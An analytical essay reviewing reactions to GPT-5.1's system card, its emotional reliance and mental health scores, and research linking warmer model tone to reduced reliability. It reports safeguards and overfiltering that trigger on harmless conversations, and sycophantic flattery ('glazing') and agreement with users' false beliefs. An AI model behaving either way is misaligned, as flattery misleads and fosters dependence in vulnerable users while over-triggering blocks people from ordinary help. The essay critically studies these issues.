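Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, read the card two days after the launch to find out whether GPT-5.1 still used a router. He found it "somewhat frustrating", with "vanishingly little detail" about what the Production Benchmarks test beyond the names of the categories. He had missed the October document that introduced the two new tests. After quoting its one-sentence definitions, he nicknamed the tests the "ChatGPT Psychosis benchmarks". The name suits the mental health category better than emotional reliance, which also covers people who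 are attached to ChatGPT but have no delusions. He did not comment on whether the scores had gone up or down.

His complaint is fair. OpenAI described the conversations only in general terms in the card, so readers cannot tell how many there were, what exactly the policy forbids or how often the grader is wrong. Privacy would be a good reason to withhold conversations drawn from users' chats, but not sample sizes or the text of the policy. OpenAI did not give this reason in the card.

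Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, noted in *GPT 5.1 Follows Custom Instructions and Glazes* that GPT-5.1 had regressed in both categories but was still well above the August version. He judged the changes between August and October "much bigger than the move to 5.1". That is right for GPT-5.1 Instant, but he did not separate the two models and so left out GPT-5.1 Thinking's large gain on mental health.

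Mowshowitz called the card's shortness disappointing but understandable, provided OpenAI could be very confident that the model was only marginally more capable. He also worried that if a new version number brought demands for a full card and a lot of expensive testing, OpenAI might release the same model as a dated update to GPT-5 instead.

This defence of a short card works best for dangers that grow with capability, such as help with biological weapons. But a change of tone could make a model encourage emotional reliance without making it more capable. GPT-5.1's tone did change, so users had reason to want more detail on this category even if the upgrade was otherwise small.

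In Fast Company Middle East's *5 things to know about OpenAI's new GPT-5.1*, a former OpenAI beta tester drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same card. He wrote that it shows GPT-5.1 Instant to be "markedly better" at detecting harmful conversations and protecting vulnerable users, but this is true only in comparison with the August version. He was using the card to reassure readers that OpenAI had made the model both livelier and safer, and the October version's higher scores would have weakened that claim.

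Other coverage did not discuss the scores. *GPT-5.1 is here*, from the German technology news site heise, covered tone, the new personality settings and people who form relationships with chatbots. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their investigation, published after the GPT-5.1 launch, but did not discuss the new model's results. The clinicians and researchers they quoted were talking about GPT-5.

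### Comments on the tone

OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 Instant as "warmer by default", explaining that users wanted AI to be enjoyable to talk to as well as smart. The company was also under commercial pressure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that Nick Turley had declared a "Code Orange" in an October message to all staff, writing that the safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo setting a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

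John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, called GPT-5.1's new style "a glaring regression". His post *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.1, Along With Renamed and New Personalities* (2025) compares how GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 Instant answered a stressed user who wanted relaxation tips, using samples from OpenAI's launch post. GPT-5 just offered some ways to ease stress, while GPT-5.1 Instant began with "I've got you, Ron" and mentioned everything the user had going on lately. Gruber objected that ChatGPT has no idea what he has going on.

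Gruber was using the word to describe the tone and did not mention the test scores, but his worry overlaps with what the emotional reliance test is for. He described the "pretend friend" manner as emotional junk food that can lead to obsessive use and isolate people from real human contact. He suspected that OpenAI had toned it down in GPT-5 because it understood the danger, and had now given in to users who missed it. His own solution was the Efficient setting, which removes most of the warmth.

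Mowshowitz had a similar reaction to OpenAI's sample of GPT-5.1 Thinking replying to a user who has spilled coffee before a meeting and feels like an idiot. According to the reply, most people would have crumbled a bit, and such mishaps make the user more likeable. He called this "outright problematic glazing" (glazing is slang for excessive flattery). Several of his readers also complained of flattery, but others found the model much nicer to talk to.

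Deepfake Watch's *Glazed And Confused* reports an analysis of more than 10,000 Reddit comments in which 63% of users disliked the update and 18% complained of a tone that was too warm, artificial or inconsistent. These percentages are weak evidence because the newsletter gives neither the source nor the method of the analysis, and Reddit commenters are not a representative sample of ChatGPT's users.

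Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's consumer products, argued in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all* that users should be able to choose the model's personality, because no single one could suit more than 800 million people, some of whom want blunt answers and others empathy. The presets OpenAI offered, such as Friendly and Efficient, change the style of the replies but not what the model can do.

She also saw limits to this, writing that if she could edit her husband's traits, she might make him always agree with her, which would be a bad idea. She warned that some people could become attached to the models at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations, which is almost exactly what the emotional reliance test covers. She described such cases as extremely rare and said OpenAI was working on them with clinicians and a new expert council. Her post appeared the same day as the card, but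 she did not mention that the new default model had scored lower in this category.

Users attached to GPT-4o had the opposite complaint. Mowshowitz quotes members of the #Keep4o campaign, who wanted OpenAI to preserve that model. They said GPT-5.1 suffered from overfiltering, "therapy-speak" and a loss of authentic voice. One reader who commented on Simo's post had come to see ChatGPT as a kind of friend, and credited it with helping them recover from psychological abuse and be more patient with other people. This reader wrote that the safety routing had too often got in the way.

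OpenAI's question-and-answer session on Reddit after the launch drew 1,100 comments, many of them hostile. By Mowshowitz's account, the company admitted that its safeguards had too many false positives, meaning they triggered when nothing was wrong, but it preferred these to missed cases. It also planned to keep the router and considered GPT-4o too psychologically risky to keep in its old form. Turley had defended the router in September as a way to handle sensitive topics "with extra care".

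The published scores cannot settle this dispute, because a reply that lectured a contented user about the value of human friends would not count as a violation.

The campaign continued into 2026. OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February, when 0.1% of users still chose it every day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune* that users were in revolt, partly because its replacement seemed cold. Within a few months, OpenAI had faced complaints that its models were too warm and that they were too cold. Ars Technica's *OpenAI walks a tricky tightrope with GPT-5.1's eight new personalities* had described this dilemma on launch day.

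### Did the warmer tone lower the emotional reliance score?

OpenAI made Instant warmer, but it is unclear whether that caused the model's worse results on emotional reliance. OpenAI gives no cause in the system card, and a new model differs from the old one in many ways besides tone.

The best experimental evidence comes from *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), a paper from the Oxford Internet Institute. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies in 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style while keeping their content. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version on questions about facts, medicine and conspiracy theories.

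The warm versions gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, because the warm models were more inclined to agree with it. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained two of the models to be cold, using the same conversations, and these did about as well as the originals or better. Warmth itself therefore probably caused the extra errors, since the cold models would have got worse too if retraining alone were the cause.

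The warm models refused plainly harmful requests about as often as before, so a standard safety test would have missed the problem. GPT-5.1 Instant showed a similar pattern, doing worse in the two new categories but resisting jailbreaks better.

However, the experiment does not show that the same thing happened at OpenAI. The researchers did not test GPT-5.1 or measure emotional reliance. Agreeing with a sad user's false belief is closer to the mental health category, but a wrong answer to a trivia question is very different from a delusion that has built up over hours. The researchers also acknowledged that commercial developers may have better ways to balance warmth with reliability than the simple training used in the experiment.

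GPT-5.1 Thinking is the main evidence against a simple link between warmth and worse results. OpenAI made that model warmer too, yet it did better on mental health and, in live traffic, on emotional reliance. Warmth might still have hurt its results a little while other changes improved them more, but a warmer model evidently does not have to do worse overall.

A cold tone doesn't guarantee good boundaries, either. The Star's *ChatGPT-5 hasn't fully fixed its most concerning problem* (2025) reports that researchers at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, tested GPT-5 on more than 350 prompts in August 2025. GPT-5 seemed colder than earlier models, but when users shared vulnerabilities, it recommended talking to a human only half as often as o3, an older OpenAI reasoning model.

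*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested the complaint that newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini each went through 14 scripted emotional conversations five times, and an automated judge scored their replies from 1 to 10. All three scored about the same for empathy, at 8.7 to 8.8. They also scored about the same for keeping appropriate boundaries between human and AI, at 9.8 to 9.9, though with every score so near the maximum, that test may be too easy to reveal a difference. The score for recognizing crises rose from 8.4 for GPT-4o to 9.2 for GPT-5-mini, while the score for avoiding harmful advice fell from 9.7 to 9.3. The change in warmth that users perceive may therefore be partly a change in how a model handles risk.

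On this evidence, warmth is only a plausible contributor to Instant's decline. OpenAI could test the idea fairly easily by running the emotional reliance conversations on GPT-5.1 Instant with the Friendly preset and again with the Efficient one, but the card includes no such comparison. A large difference between the presets would be strong evidence that the default tone contributed. A small one would not rule that out, because Ibrahim and colleagues found that instructing a model to be warm had a weaker and less consistent effect than training it to be.

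### Criticism of OpenAI's testing in general

Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, welcomed the October figures because they gave some sense of the scale of the problem. But he took the clinicians' ratings of the October version as a sign that OpenAI "still has a ways to go". Newton discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, an OpenAI rival.

He also criticised OpenAI's sample reply to a user who prefers AIs to people, because its closing question invites the user to compliment the model. The question could also help reveal why the user finds people difficult.

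Newton saw little agreement on how to respond well to a crisis, since users can easily ignore a hotline number. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told him the company was exploring ways to connect people with mental health experts or an emergency contact at the press of a button. Heidecke said OpenAI needed to do "a lot more work with the experts" to find the best approach.

*ChatGPT: OpenAI's safety upgrade offers an illusion of care*, in the London newspaper City AM, objected that OpenAI had defined desirable behaviour itself and measured it in controlled tests, which could paint "a rosier picture" than everyday use. It also asked how often a chatbot's intervention prevents harm. Newton similarly wanted new data within six months to a year on whether the changes had made the harms less common. The Production Benchmarks cannot supply this data because they grade the model's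 reply and do not track what happens to the user.

OpenAI has partial answers to these criticisms. Its offline tests are deliberately harder than everyday use, which should make the scores look worse, and it also made estimates from live traffic. On the definitions, OpenAI wrote that clinicians had validated its areas of focus. It chose psychosis and mania because they are relatively common emergencies with intense symptoms, and left out depression because its work on suicide and self-harm already addressed the most acute cases. Critics can still object that OpenAI writes the policy, picks the conversations and runs the grader.

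Outside experts had some evidence of their own, though it was about GPT-5 rather than GPT-5.1. In October 2025, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab involved, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the particular condition, but could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI replied that it had made its safeguards in long conversations meaningfully more reliable.

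The MIT lab that had worked with OpenAI on its first study of attachment also found that GPT-5 was much improved in simulated crises but still did less well when users described feeling addicted to chatbots. The emotional reliance test covers a similar problem.

Complaints about missing detail returned with GPT-5.2. Mashable's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2, claiming it hallucinates less and responds better to mental illness* (2025) reported OpenAI's claim of better responses to distressed users, but said that Mashable could not verify the results and that the card had "scant details" on how OpenAI measured them. The article discloses that Mashable's parent company, Ziff Davis, is suing OpenAI over copyright, but Willison had made much the same complaint a month earlier. OpenAI did repeat its earlier caveats in the GPT-5.2 card, and cautioned that scores for older models may vary slightly from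 those published at launch.

More detail would have helped readers check OpenAI's broader claims. Simo told Axios, in *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025), that the company was improving "on pretty much every dimension of safety". In the launch post, which Mashable quoted, OpenAI promised fewer undesirable responses from both GPT-5.2 models than from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5. But the card's table shows GPT-5.2 Instant doing no better than GPT-5.1 Instant on emotional reliance, and worse on harassment and hate.
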